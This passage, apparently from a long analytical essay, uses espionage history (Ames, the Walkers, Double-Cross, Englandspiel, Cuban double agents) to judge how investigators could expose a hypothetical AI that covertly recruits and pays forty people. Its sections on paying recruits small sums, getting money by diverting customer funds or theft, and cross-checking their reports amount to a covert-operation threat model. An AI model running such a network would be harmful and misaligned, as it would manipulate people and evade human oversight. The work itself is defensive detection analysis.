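| 17 May | $9,000 on 18 May | 1 |
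| 2 July | $5,000 on 5 July | 3 |
| 31 July | $8,500 on 31 July | 0 |

Grimes was convinced at once. A rough calculation shows that three matches were unlikely to happen by chance. The FBI eventually identified more than fourteen meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, or about one a month. If meetings took place every 28 days, a deposit made on a random day would have a 3 in 28 chance, or about one in nine, of falling one to three days after a meeting. The chance that all three deposits would do so is about one in 800.

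However, the third deposit was on the same day as the lunch, so the calculation should also count the day of the meeting. Each deposit then has a 4 in 28 chance of matching, or one in seven, and the chance of three in a row rises to one in 343.

Both results are valid only if the deposits were independent of one another and investigators did not pick the three matches from a longer list. If Ames had made thirty cash deposits on random days, about four would have matched by chance. The Justice Department's inspector general reported that his large cash deposits usually followed the meetings by one business day, so the pattern apparently did not depend on a few selected dates.

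The chance of a coincidental match also rises with the number of suspects. If all 29 people on the shorter list had been innocent, and each had held similar meetings and made three deposits at random, there would still have been about an 8 per cent chance that at least one of them showed three matches. Of the 29, the team examined only Ames's finances, so it never compared the others' deposits with their meetings.

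The dates helped to rule out other explanations for the money. Grimes had worried that Ames might be smuggling drugs or emeralds from Colombia, but a smuggler would have no obvious reason to deposit cash just after lunch with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI's Washington office also had records of many meetings between Ames and Chuvakhin that Ames had not reported.

Later bank records led to an account in Zurich, and by mid-1993 investigators had found $1,326,310 that Ames's salary and other known income could not explain. The FBI had opened its own investigation that spring. It searched his rubbish and found a torn note about a secret meeting in Bogotá. He went there on 1 November 1993, and agents listening to his calls home learnt that he had met his handler. They detected deposits of about $43,200 between 3 and 10 November. This match between a meeting and deposits is better evidence than the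 matches from 1985, because the FBI knew about the meeting before it looked for the money. Agents arrested Ames on 21 February 1994, and he received a life sentence.

### Spies with little or no money

Few spies become as rich as Ames. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, analyses an American government database of people arrested and convicted of espionage between 1945 and 1998. For 115 of the cases, it estimates how much they received:

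| Total received | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 |
| $50 to $1,000 | 14 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 22 |
| $100,000 to $1,000,000 | 8 |
| $1,000,000 or more | 4 |

About 70 per cent received less than $10,000 in all. Only twelve received $100,000 or more (the figure in the accompanying text is ten), usually over many years. Investigators looking for unexplained wealth would have found little in most cases.

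Many of the spies may still have wanted money. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, judged it the main motive in 55.4 per cent of 139 American cases, but they counted people who were arrested before they were paid. Many of Fischer's 51 also received nothing because investigators caught them early. The database may understate how common large payments are, since it leaves out spies who were never caught and relies on public information about the rest.

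Others spied out of conviction and did not ask for payment. Taylor and Snow found that ideology was the main motive in 23.7 per cent of their cases. Even these spies may leave a financial trail, because intelligence officers learn to introduce money early. A payment and a signed receipt make the arrangement feel like a contract, and a source who depends on the money is easier to control. Jonathan Pollard, an American who spied for Israel, seems to have begun spying out of sympathy for the country, but his handlers promised him $30,000 a year.

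### Paying forty recruits

An AI handler would also have to give its recruits some reason to work for it. The five members of the test network who know they work for an AI might do so out of belief or fear, and investigators would then have no payments to find. But the twenty-five who think they have an ordinary employer will expect wages.

Those wages could be too small for anyone around them to notice. If each of the forty recruits does one $50 task a week, each earns $2,600 a year, which might pay for a holiday but not a house in Arlington. In total, the AI pays out $2,000 a week, or $104,000 a year. A payment company's records would show all of that money leaving one account, and the date and recipient of every transfer. But forty small weekly payments look like a cleaning firm's payroll, so the company might see no reason to report them. Once police have arrested one recruit, they can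 ask who else the account has paid.

A recruit who believes the job is genuine can also sincerely explain the money to a bank. The Ames inquiry shows why investigators should check even a plausible explanation. For such a recruit, they would need to find out whether the employer exists, what it does and who runs it.

#### Following cryptocurrency

Some states now use cryptocurrency to pay people they recruit online. Since 2024 Israeli prosecutors have charged dozens of people with carrying out tasks for Iranian handlers who contacted them online. The alleged payments were often in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, records every transfer in a public ledger, which identifies the sender and recipient by strings of characters called addresses rather than by name.

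Police who seize a recruit's phone may find the cryptocurrency address that received the money. They can then look up the address that sent it, where that address got its money, and whom else it paid. When several addresses contribute to one payment, analysts often infer that the same person controls them all, though this can be wrong. Tracing is most useful when it leads to an exchange, a company that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Exchanges in many countries must identify their customers, so police with a court order may get a name and a bank account.

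In 2024 Polish police arrested a Canadian teenager, a low-level recruit whom Russia's Federal Security Service had paid in bitcoin. Reuters reported in 2025 that analysts had traced the payments back through intermediate addresses to one that had handled hundreds of millions of dollars. But an address that busy may belong to a broker with many customers, so the other people it paid were not necessarily spies. Tracing can also leave large gaps, as it did with Jan Marsalek's payments to Orlin Roussev.

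An AI could use the same currencies, and the ledger would record its payments too. If investigators traced them to an exchange, the customer in its records might be a person whose account the AI had borrowed or stolen, or a recruit who had opened one for it. That person might know nothing about the other payments.

#### Where the AI gets the money

A spy service has a government budget, but an AI handler has to earn money, steal it or divert funds entrusted to it. If it spends a customer's money, the customer's accountant may notice payments that nobody ordered. If it steals, the victim may go to the police. Either the accountant's discovery or the victim's report could expose the AI without anyone suspecting a recruit, though at first the case would probably look like ordinary fraud.

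Investigators could also use Grimes's method on very small payments, because it depends on dates and times rather than amounts. Suppose police suspect a recruit of three break-ins and find that a $50 payment arrived within an hour after each. If the recruit received one payment a week at a random time, the chance of a match would be one in 168 for each break-in and about one in 4.7 million for all three. As with Ames, the match would be much weaker evidence if the police had searched thousands of people's accounts to find it. It would link the payments to the break-ins, but it wouldn't show whether a person or an AI had sent them.

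## Careless conduct, reports by relatives and failed approaches

The inquiry into Aldrich Ames's money began because a colleague noticed he had become rich. Other sources have been exposed because they made a mistake in front of a stranger, because a relative reported them, or because an offer to spy reached someone who passed it to the authorities. In each case, an outsider has to notice something, understand what it means and be willing to report it, and whoever receives the report has to take it seriously.

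Some blunders are very crude. Taylor and Snow describe Robert Haguewood, who told a stranger on the next bar stool, an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets. Another man threw a package containing classified papers and a note asking for money over the wall of the Soviet embassy in Washington. The Soviets took it for a bomb and called the fire department, which carried it away. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how often spies made such mistakes and worried that a skilful spy might be very hard to catch.

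### What Barbara Walker knew

In 1967 John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, walked into the Soviet embassy with a sample of the key lists for a top-secret cipher machine. He spied for more than 17 years and compromised at least a million classified messages, according to the FBI summary *The Year of the Spy*. He also recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, his brother Arthur and his son Michael.

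His wife, Barbara, knew almost from the start that he was spying. *Windflyer* (Andress and Batvinis, 2015), a history co-written by an FBI agent who worked on the case, records that she even went with him on spying trips. They divorced in 1976. In January 1984 she asked a friend to read tarot cards to help her decide whether to go to the FBI. In *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* (LaFraniere and Marcus, 1985), the friend said Barbara wasn't sure whether John was really spying or just boasting. This conflicts with the account of the trips, so Barbara may have told the friend less than she knew.

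That July she visited Norfolk, Virginia, and found that John had a house, a plane and a houseboat. Crime Library's *Family of Spies* describes how she demanded $10,000 and he refused. She then told Michael she would report his father. Michael begged her not to and warned John, who said she would keep quiet if she knew her son was involved. Each man thought the other had agreed to tell her, and neither did. She later said she would never have gone to the authorities if she had known Michael was involved.

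### Six months from the call to the arrest

Barbara telephoned the FBI's Boston office on 17 November 1984, after several drinks. An agent met her about two weeks later. She drank scotch throughout the interview, and he dismissed her story as the ramblings of a bitter former wife. A copy of his report did not reach the Norfolk office, near John's home, until the end of February.

FBI agent Robert Hunter noticed that Barbara's description of "dead drops", hidden places where a source and handler leave packages for each other, was remarkably accurate. Her daughter Laura then told the FBI that John had tried to recruit her while she was an army communications operator. Both women passed polygraph tests, and the FBI opened a full investigation on 12 March. Even then, it doubted some of what Barbara said. ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022) notes that the bureau thought $35,000 was too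 much for John to have collected from a single drop.

Accounts differ on whether John had any warning. ClearanceJobs reports that Barbara called both brothers to say she had contacted the FBI, and that John did not believe her. Andress and Batvinis write that she told only Arthur, who did not pass the warning on.

John was a private detective engaged to a police officer, so agents did not dare follow him at first. In April they got a court order to tap his telephones, although they had no evidence of recent spying. On 16 May his mother rang to say his favourite aunt had died. He said he could not go to the funeral that weekend because he had something to do, and he gave other callers conflicting accounts of his plans.

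On Sunday 19 May agents followed John towards Washington by car and plane, lost him in rural Maryland for about three hours, and found him again that evening. He left a bag containing 129 stolen Navy documents by a roadside. But agents had picked up a drinks can he had put out as a signal, and the Soviet officer who was supposed to see it drove home. Agents arrested John at a motel at 3.30 the next morning. This was 184 days after Barbara's call, and her report had taken more than a hundred of those days to reach Norfolk.

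One of the recruits, Whitworth, had tried to confess even earlier. Between May and August 1984 he sent anonymous letters to the FBI in San Francisco, signed "Rus", admitting that he had spied and asking for immunity. The government would not grant immunity by letter, and he stopped writing. The FBI arrested him in June 1985, after Barbara had misidentified him slightly as "Wentworth".

### Caught at the first attempt

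Of the Americans caught spying between 1945 and 1977, 23 per cent were caught on their first attempt. From 1978 to the mid-1990s the figure was 38 per cent. Taylor and Snow, who calculated both figures, attribute much of the increase to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The act let a special court approve wiretaps in secret, which made the evidence easier to use at trial. The court approved an average of 530 surveillance orders a year from 1980 to 1994, compared with about 177 a year approved by attorneys general between 1965 and 1974.

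Wiretaps are especially good at catching volunteers, because a volunteer has to contact the other side before anyone has given him a safe way to do it. Taylor and Snow count at least 16 people since 1976 who telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in to offer secrets. The FBI found out, met them, bought what they had and arrested them. But Walker and Ames both walked in and then spied for years.

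Fischer, using the Defense Security Service's database of 148 cases, found that investigators caught almost 40 per cent of volunteers in the act but stopped only 7 per cent of recruited spies before they did any damage. The second figure would be only two of the 30 spies recruited by foreign services, or four of 55 if it also covers those recruited by family and friends.

The gap probably has several causes. A foreign service chooses its recruits, and its officers can arrange secure contact before asking for anything secret. Volunteers come forward on their own initiative, and many are young. The largest group in Fischer's data began between the ages of 20 and 24. People stopped before passing anything were also more likely to abuse drink or drugs than those who succeeded.

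Part of the gap may come from how the database counts cases. A volunteer whose offer fails is often arrested and convicted of espionage, but a target who refuses a foreign officer's approach has committed no crime and so never enters the database. The 7 per cent therefore measures only how often recruitment failed after the target had agreed, and most failures may occur before then.

Volunteers made up a larger share of spies from the 1980s onwards, which could explain some of the rise in the rate of first-attempt arrests from 23 to 38 per cent, but probably not all of it. A larger share of volunteers would push up the rate even if the FBI had become no better at its job. If Fischer's rates for volunteers and recruits had both stayed constant, volunteers would have had to go from 48 to 94 per cent of spies to produce the full rise. Over the whole period they were 62 per cent.

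### Offers that foreign governments passed on

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer with the US Navy, wrote to a country friendly to the United States. The Maritime Executive's *Husband and Wife Each Get 20 Years for Selling Nuclear-Sub Secrets* identifies the country as Brazil. According to the FBI's sworn account, *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), he posted a package on 1 April 2020 containing Navy documents and instructions for replying by encrypted email. The FBI's attaché in the country obtained it that December, and an FBI officer replied, posing as the country's representative.

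Toebbe suspected that an adversary had intercepted his first message, and he asked for a signal in Washington to prove who he was dealing with. The FBI arranged one at a site connected with the country, which it could hardly have done without that government's help. The signal satisfied Toebbe, and on 26 June 2021 agents watched him leave a memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at a spot in West Virginia. His encryption worked as intended, but it didn't protect him because the person reading his messages was an FBI officer.

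His wife, Diana, a teacher, stood about a metre away and appeared to be keeping watch. Unlike Barbara Walker, who eventually reported her husband, Diana Toebbe was helping hers. He was sentenced to 232 months in prison and she to 262, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

Nathan Laatsch worked in information technology for the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) Insider Threat Division, which looks for disloyal employees. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly government to offer secrets because he objected to the Trump administration. The Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* attributes the case only to "a tip". The Washington Examiner's *Did a DIA spy sell out America because he hates Trump?*, an opinion piece that cites German media, reports that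 he wrote to Germany's foreign intelligence service and that it told the Americans.

Laatsch had also made a mistake himself. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that he sent photographs of two identity cards to prove where he worked, with his name and face blacked out, and that the FBI identified him from details he had left visible on one of them. He wrote to an undercover FBI agent that he would notice if his office opened a case on him, but the FBI had already opened one. Agents arrested him on 29 May 2025, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

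Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, notes in ClearanceJobs that both men went undetected until the countries they had approached told the United States. That depended on each government valuing American goodwill more than American secrets, whereas Russia had no reason to report Ames. Failed offers lead to court cases and press releases, but governments keep quiet about the offers they accept, so the public record makes volunteering look less likely to succeed than it is.

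### People who receive an approach online

Foreign services also make recruitment offers themselves, now in bulk. In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about Chinese military intelligence. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes thousands of adverts that Chinese officers had placed on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork while posing as recruiters and consultants for front companies outside China. The officers then ranked the CVs they received by how likely each applicant was to have access to sensitive information, according to UK Defence Journal's *Five Eyes warn of Chinese spies posing as job recruiters*.

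It is not known how many targets report such approaches. In October 2023 the head of MI5 said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. MI5 might have learnt of these approaches from the targets, from the companies that run the sites or by watching the recruiters, but there seems to be no published breakdown. Many targets may never realise that they have anything to report. Such an approach is harder to recognise than a walk-in's offer to spy at an embassy, because it can look like an ordinary job advert, such as one for a consultant on Pacific security.

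Recruiting in bulk is still risky for the recruiter, because a single applicant who becomes suspicious can expose an advert. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, argues in TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline* that AI lets intelligence services run thousands of recruiting conversations at once. His company sells protection against insiders, so he has an interest in the threat looking large. But if he is right, more people will also turn down approaches and could report them.

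The same applies to the test network. If the AI had to approach 400 people to find its forty recruits, and each of the other 360 had a one in 200 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 84 per cent. These numbers are invented. The report might also be only a complaint about a strange job offer, which the police would file with thousands of ordinary scams.

### Families, doubts and public converts

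Relatives could also expose an AI handler's recruits. Suppose that each of the fifteen who know or suspect that something is wrong confides in one person, and that each of those people has a 5 per cent chance a year of going to the police. The chance that at least one does so within a year is then about 54 per cent. If only the five who know about the AI confide in anyone, it falls to 23 per cent. The 5 per cent figure may be too high, since Barbara Walker waited about seventeen years and relatives who never report anyone don't appear in the record.

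Some people have already taken up what they believed was a chatbot's cause, and many did so in public. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners thought they had awakened a conscious being, usually in ChatGPT. They posted manifestos and appeals for AI rights, with much of the text written by the chatbot, and shared prompts meant to produce the same persona for other people. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of these personas, in February 2026, users campaigned openly to keep it.

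In May 2025 Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners believed that ChatGPT had given them a sacred mission. The interviewees had shared their worries with friends and on online forums. The following month The New York Times reported that Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had cut himself off from friends and family after ChatGPT advised him to have minimal interaction with other people. A handler might give the same advice to keep a recruit's relatives from noticing anything. But ChatGPT later encouraged Torres to expose it to the press, and he did.

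These people are a poor guide to how a secret recruit would behave. Lopez found her cases by searching public posts, so she missed anyone who kept quiet. For many of them, spreading the message was the whole task, and they had no crime to hide. Nobody was paying them, whereas a paid recruit would lose income by talking. They do show that some people who feel chosen by an AI want others to know, which would endanger any handler who relied on believers.

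They may also have made a true report harder to believe. The New York Times said its technology journalists had received many messages from people whom ChatGPT had told to reveal some hidden truth. If one of the five wrote to the police that an AI was giving him secret orders, an officer might well treat the letter as another such message, just as the Boston agent attributed Barbara Walker's story to drink and bitterness. Hunter believed her because she described the drops correctly. A recruit would need to offer similar details that the police could check, such as a payment they could trace or an errand they could confirm.

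## Double agents and sources under enemy control

Investigators who find a source can sometimes learn more by taking over the source's contact with the handler than by making an arrest. A captured source who agrees to keep reporting under their control becomes a double agent. So does a "dangle", a volunteer who offers to spy for the other side but has worked for the investigators from the start. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes how the KGB sent a dangle, Aleksandr Zhomov, to the CIA in the 1980s as part of a disinformation campaign to protect Aldrich Ames.

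A double agent deceives the handler, but a counterintelligence officer can also deceive the source by posing as the handler, as FBI officers did with Robert Lipka.

Each method works only if the person it deceives can't reliably check who is on the other end. A declassified CIA paper sets four tests for a prospective double agent: whether he is holding anything back, whether he can stay in place, whether the other side trusts him and whether the service can control his communications.

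### What a handler gives away

Arthur Owens, a Welsh-born electrical engineer whom the British called SNOW, worked for both British intelligence and Germany's Abwehr before the Second World War. In January 1939 the Germans sent him a ticket to collect a suitcase containing a radio transmitter from Victoria Station. British police detained him on 4 September, the day after war began, and he agreed to use the transmitter from his cell in Wandsworth Prison. In his first message, he asked his German handler to meet him in Holland. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), an official report written in 1945, treats that message as the start of the whole British double-agent system.

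The Germans soon began to give away their other contacts. At a meeting on the Continent, they handed Owens money and tiny photographs of documents. One was of a letter to CHARLIE, another recruit, whom they told Owens to contact. CHARLIE turned out to be loyal to Britain. The Germans also gave many of their newly arriving spies the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always already under British control.

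The problem gets worse for the sponsoring service as the other side controls more of its sources. Suppose a service has ten sources in a country and investigators control eight of them. If the service gives a newcomer one of the ten names at random, there is an 80 per cent chance that the name leads to the investigators. If it gives two names for safety, the chance that at least one leads to them rises to about 98 per cent.

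A handler's questions show what the sponsoring service doesn't know and what it may be planning. As Masterman points out, an army that intends to land in south-west England will ask few questions about the defences of the south-east. If it stops asking about beaches altogether, it has probably given up the invasion.

The Germans sent their supposed spies in Britain about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945, which helped pay for the British operation. The amount they sent each spy was also a rough measure of how much they trusted him.

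### Britain's Double-Cross system

MI5 ran the double agents day to day. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, met weekly to decide what the agents could tell the Germans. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired it. A double agent had to send accurate information for months before the Germans would believe a lie, so the committee had to find facts that would impress them without doing much harm. It also checked that the double agents did not contradict one another, or agree so closely that the Germans would suspect a single author.

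MI5 made its double agents do as much as possible of what they claimed to have done. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the double agent went there, or MI5 sent someone in his place. This mattered if the agent later had to meet his handler in a neutral country. Masterman gives the example of a man who claimed to have escaped through France. An interrogator might ask him about the ferry at a certain river, and if he had never been there, he would describe a ferry where there was only a bridge. The Germans had sent Eddie Chapman to sabotage the De Havilland aircraft factory at Hatfield, so the British faked an attack. MI5's *Eddie Chapman* records that they camouflaged the site on the night of 29 January 1943.

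#### How the British knew that the Germans believed them

A handler who suspects a double agent can keep sending him friendly messages, so praise from the handler proves very little. The British had better evidence because they could read what the Germans told one another. A double agent's report went by radio or letter to an Abwehr station, which often repeated it to headquarters in Germany. The British intercepted the messages to headquarters and could see whether the station had passed the report on, how it described the source and what the German forces then did.

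British codebreakers were reading the Abwehr's simpler hand ciphers by April 1940. Owens had helped them by revealing the frequencies, times and message headings the Abwehr used. In December 1941 they also broke the Abwehr's version of the Enigma cipher machine, according to The National Archives' *Government Code and Cypher School*. Double agents helped with this too, because when an Abwehr station repeated a report that MI5 had helped to write, the codebreakers already knew roughly what the enciphered message said. They eventually read 140,000 Abwehr Enigma messages, according to HistoryNet.

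The British found their most successful double agent through these messages. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard, had persuaded the Abwehr in Madrid that he was spying in Britain, but he was in Lisbon with a tourist guide and some library books, inventing reports and several subordinate sources. He knew so little about Britain that he described men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine. When he told the British what he was doing, they found it ludicrous and turned him away.

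In February 1942 the codebreakers found the Madrid station forwarding reports that matched Pujol's story. On 2 April they read another, about an imaginary convoy from Liverpool to Malta, and then saw the German navy order an attack on the convoy. The order was much stronger evidence that the Germans believed him than praise would have been, because it committed ships to acting on his report. The British brought him to England that month and called him GARBO.

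With MI5's help, he expanded his imaginary network to about thirty people. Three days after the Normandy landings of June 1944, he told the Germans that the landings were a feint and that the main attack would come at Calais. HistoryNet credits this message with keeping seven German divisions away from Normandy for two weeks, although a much larger deception had already encouraged the Germans to expect an attack at Calais. The Germans awarded him the Iron Cross.

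#### How complete the control was

In July 1942 an MI5 officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Robertson, reported that MI5 controlled every active German spy network in Britain. Decrypted German messages had led directly to the capture of seven of the 23 spies the Germans sent to Britain in 1941. The messages also supported Robertson's claim, since a source MI5 did not control should eventually have appeared in them. But a source whose reports never went by radio might not have appeared, and Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)* calls complete control "an article of faith".

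Masterman makes the claim only for the period from the fall of France in June 1940 to the return of British armies there in 1944. Most travellers could then reach Britain only through Sweden or Portugal, which made them easier to check. Even so, at least one agent, Jan Willem ter Braak, stayed at large. He parachuted in during the autumn of 1940 and shot himself in Cambridge about five months later.

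### Englandspiel and the missing mistakes

The Germans did much the same to the British in the Netherlands, in an operation called Englandspiel, or "the England game". The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, sent Dutch recruits there with radios. In March 1942 the Germans arrested an SOE radio operator, Huub Lauwers, and made him transmit to London under their control.

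SOE had told Lauwers to garble every sixteenth letter, so that a message without the errors would show that something was wrong. According to Time's *Operation North Pole*, he left the errors out. SOE still treated him as free and told him where it would drop more people and supplies.

Germans were waiting for each new arrival, who often brought another radio that they could take over. According to the CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), the Germans were running 11 radio links with London by November 1943. The links also led them to people SOE had not sent. In March 1943 they used what they had learnt to break up a Dutch resistance committee led by Koos Vorrink, along with a spying and sabotage group attached to it. Later, London used one of the links to arrange the first Dutch contact for a man called BRUTUS, who had come to help the underground press, but the contact was working for the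 Germans. BRUTUS asked the contact to get another man safely to Paris, and the Germans arrested that man with a large amount of spy material.

The German radio game ended because two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped and reached Switzerland. London's messages then became dull, and in April 1944 the German officer in charge, Hermann Giskes, sent London a sarcastic farewell. The Germans had captured more than fifty people, most of whom died in concentration camps.

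#### Why London ignored the signals

Free operators sometimes forgot their security checks, so a missing check did not prove capture. Suppose 1 per cent of operators are under enemy control and never give the check, while a free operator forgets it in one message out of ten. After one message without the check, the chance that the operator is under control is about 9 per cent. After three in a row, it is about 91 per cent. That second figure would be lower if some operators often forgot the check, but London received far more than three messages.

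Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, noticed another clue in that the Dutch operators never made coding mistakes so bad that London couldn't read their messages, as operators elsewhere in Europe sometimes did. He suspected that the Dutch operators were working under German supervision, with plenty of time to check their coding, but he did not persuade his superiors.

After the war a Dutch inquiry failed to explain the disaster, and The Spectator (1953) noted that it left a suspicion of treachery at SOE's headquarters. Van der Mandele, an economist who has studied the case, thinks a better explanation is "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to one's beliefs. He points out that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy had taken over radios, so a traitor in the Dutch section is less needed to explain the failure. SOE also had a motive to believe in its Dutch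 network. Until March 1943, Van der Mandele writes, its only other main achievements to show the government were its secret armies in France and a sabotage operation in Norway.

### Cuba's double agents

On 6 June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and defected to American diplomats. He told the CIA that nearly every source it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was working for Fidel Castro's government. Some had been loyal to Castro from the beginning, and Cuban intelligence had turned others. The columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that false information from these sources had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

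Aspillaga said he had taken part in at least 55 operations against the CIA, which would have put him in a position to know about some of this. But "nearly every" was his own estimate, and it reached the public through unnamed officials. A former American counterintelligence official doubted his importance and told the Miami Herald that he sounded "more like a cop".

The Cuban government then supported much of Aspillaga's story by putting double agents on television, where they described deceiving the CIA for as long as 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because Havana wanted to distract attention from the defection and lost little by naming people whom Aspillaga could already identify.

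The CIA may have been easier to fool because it didn't take its opponents seriously. Retired CIA analyst Brian Latell, quoted in SPYSCAPE's *How Cuban Spies Became World-Class Intelligence Traffickers*, writes that Americans regarded Cuban intelligence officers as "bush-league amateurs" until Aspillaga defected. A good report from Havana therefore looked like a CIA success rather than a Cuban deception.

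### Why handlers go on believing

German handlers had personal reasons to defend their sources. Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run a source, and the officer's prestige, and probably his income, depended on how good the source seemed. When officers in Berlin had doubts, the handler defended the source. The senior officers who received the reports seldom knew enough about a case to notice contradictions.

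A false report did not always expose the double agent who sent it. Several times the British had double agents warn of an invasion of Norway, and expected to lose them when no invasion came. The Germans decided instead that the source had exaggerated, that the British had changed their plans or that a British deception had fooled him. These were reasonable explanations, since honest sources often make mistakes. The Germans even went on trusting a double agent whom the British tried to expose on purpose. The British had him make obvious blunders so that the Germans would think they were bad at running double agents and trust the others more.

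Masterman admits that British officers could also become too attached to their own cases. MI5 tried to limit this by controlling all the double agents centrally, but its main protection was being able to check the Germans' reactions in their own messages. Neither the Abwehr in Britain nor SOE in the Netherlands had comparable access to the other side's messages.

Handlers can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a genuine source. The Germans had believed invented reports from Lisbon, but they undervalued the secret documents that Elyesa Bazna, a valet to the British ambassador in Turkey, photographed for them in 1943 and 1944. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) explains that German leaders did so partly because they did not want to believe that the Allies might win.

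### Posing as the handler

An investigator posing as a handler can obtain proof against suspects who have stopped spying. Kendall Myers, a State Department intelligence analyst who retired in 2007, had spied for Cuba for nearly 30 years with his wife, Gwendolyn. The Independent reported that he had been under investigation for three years when the FBI approached him in this way.

On 15 April 2009 a man working for the FBI stopped Myers in Washington and said a Cuban intelligence official, whom he named, had sent him. He wished Myers a happy birthday and gave him a cigar. Myers agreed to meet at a hotel later that day and offered to bring his wife, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official and Wife Arrested for Serving as Illegal Agents*. An approach from Havana would not have seemed strange, because a suspected Cuban officer in Mexico had been emailing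 the couple to ask them to visit.

The FBI recorded four meetings on video. The couple described their code names, their trips to meet Cuban officers and how they had passed on material by swapping trolleys in a supermarket. Kendall Myers assured the false handler they had always watched carefully for surveillance. At the last meeting, on 4 June, he disclosed top-secret information and admitted he had already given it to Cuba. The FBI arrested them that day.

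People sometimes boast to a handler, so investigators need to check what they say. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison* lists travel records, a shortwave radio, handwritten notes and Cuban radio messages from 1996 and 1997 as evidence that supported the confessions. The former official and Gwendolyn Myers, who received 81 months, both pleaded guilty.

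The method is more open to dispute when the suspect is known to have passed secrets only to the false handler. Diaz (2009), in *Spies Like Them*, quotes the Attorney General on a scientist whom prosecutors charged with attempted espionage after he gave classified information to an FBI officer posing as a foreign one. Such a case shows what the suspect was willing to do, but there may be no foreign handler or network for investigators to find.

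### Taking over an AI's recruits

An AI handler would have trouble knowing who was answering its messages. It can't meet a recruit in Lisbon, and if it asks about the ferry by message, a police officer holding the recruit's phone may reply. If one member of the test network cooperated, the police would see what the AI asked for, which accounts it paid from and perhaps where another recruit was going to collect a parcel. Even one of the twenty-five who think they have an ordinary employer could help in this way, because they could give the police their instructions without knowing who sent them.

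The police could also apply for the AI's jobs, although recognising its advert would be harder than getting hired. Suppose there are 400 applicants, twenty of them false identities run by the police. If the AI chooses forty applicants at random, the chance that it hires at least one of the false identities is about 88 per cent. A single officer could run several identities, since nobody has to come to an interview. MI5 usually failed when it tried to tempt the Abwehr into recruiting someone, apparently because German officers trusted only people they had found themselves. An AI that hires from an open advert might not have that preference.

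#### Comparing the reports

The AI can compare reports from all forty recruits within minutes, whereas the Abwehr's senior officers rarely compared their agents' reports closely. Suppose the police control ten of the forty and one of the ten sends a false report. If the AI asks another recruit, chosen at random, to check it, the chance that the police also control that recruit is nine in 39, or 23 per cent, so the AI would probably detect the lie.

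But the police can learn a great deal without lying. Masterman thought that just knowing what the enemy was receiving was a large gain. A recruit under police control could deliver harmless parcels and report truthfully to the AI, while continuing to show the police its accounts and instructions. This would become harder if the AI ordered a break-in. The police would have to refuse, delay or stage it, and a second recruit sent to the scene might discover that it was staged.

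#### AI-made lies and AI lie detectors

Mulligan warns intelligence officers that their sources may already be using AI to invent secrets. A source can give a language model the names of his colleagues, the structure of his office and his old reports, and ask it to write plausible new reports. Convincing false photographs and documents used to require help from an intelligence service, usually one running a double agent, but now anyone can make them.

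An AI handler would face the same problem with much smaller lies. A recruit offered $50 to deliver a parcel across town could skip the trip and send a generated photograph of the parcel on a doorstep. If several recruits cheated like this, the AI could not tell from a false photograph which of them was working with the police.

Mulligan also thinks AI can help check sources. He suggests that drones could confirm where a source works and whom he meets, and that an AI system could hold the first conversation with a walk-in, so officers need not expose themselves to dangles and fabricators. He cites a 2025 system that uses facial movements, gaze and head position to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field.

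Even a moderate fall in accuracy would produce many more false accusations. Suppose two of the forty recruits are working with the police. A test that is right 98 per cent of the time about both liars and truth-tellers would probably identify both, and would wrongly flag fewer than one of the other 38 on average. At 80 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag between seven and eight. The test also needs video, which an AI that deals with its recruits by text would not have.

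In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported worse results from a series of experiments in which AI models judged whether people were lying. When the people were under interrogation, the models recognised about 86 per cent of lies but only about 20 per cent of true statements, because they called most people liars. On an equal mix of lies and true statements, that is about 53 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance. A handler that relied on such judgements would drop most of its honest recruits. Newer models may do better, and neither study tested what a handler could learn by questioning the same person for months.

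#### A false employer

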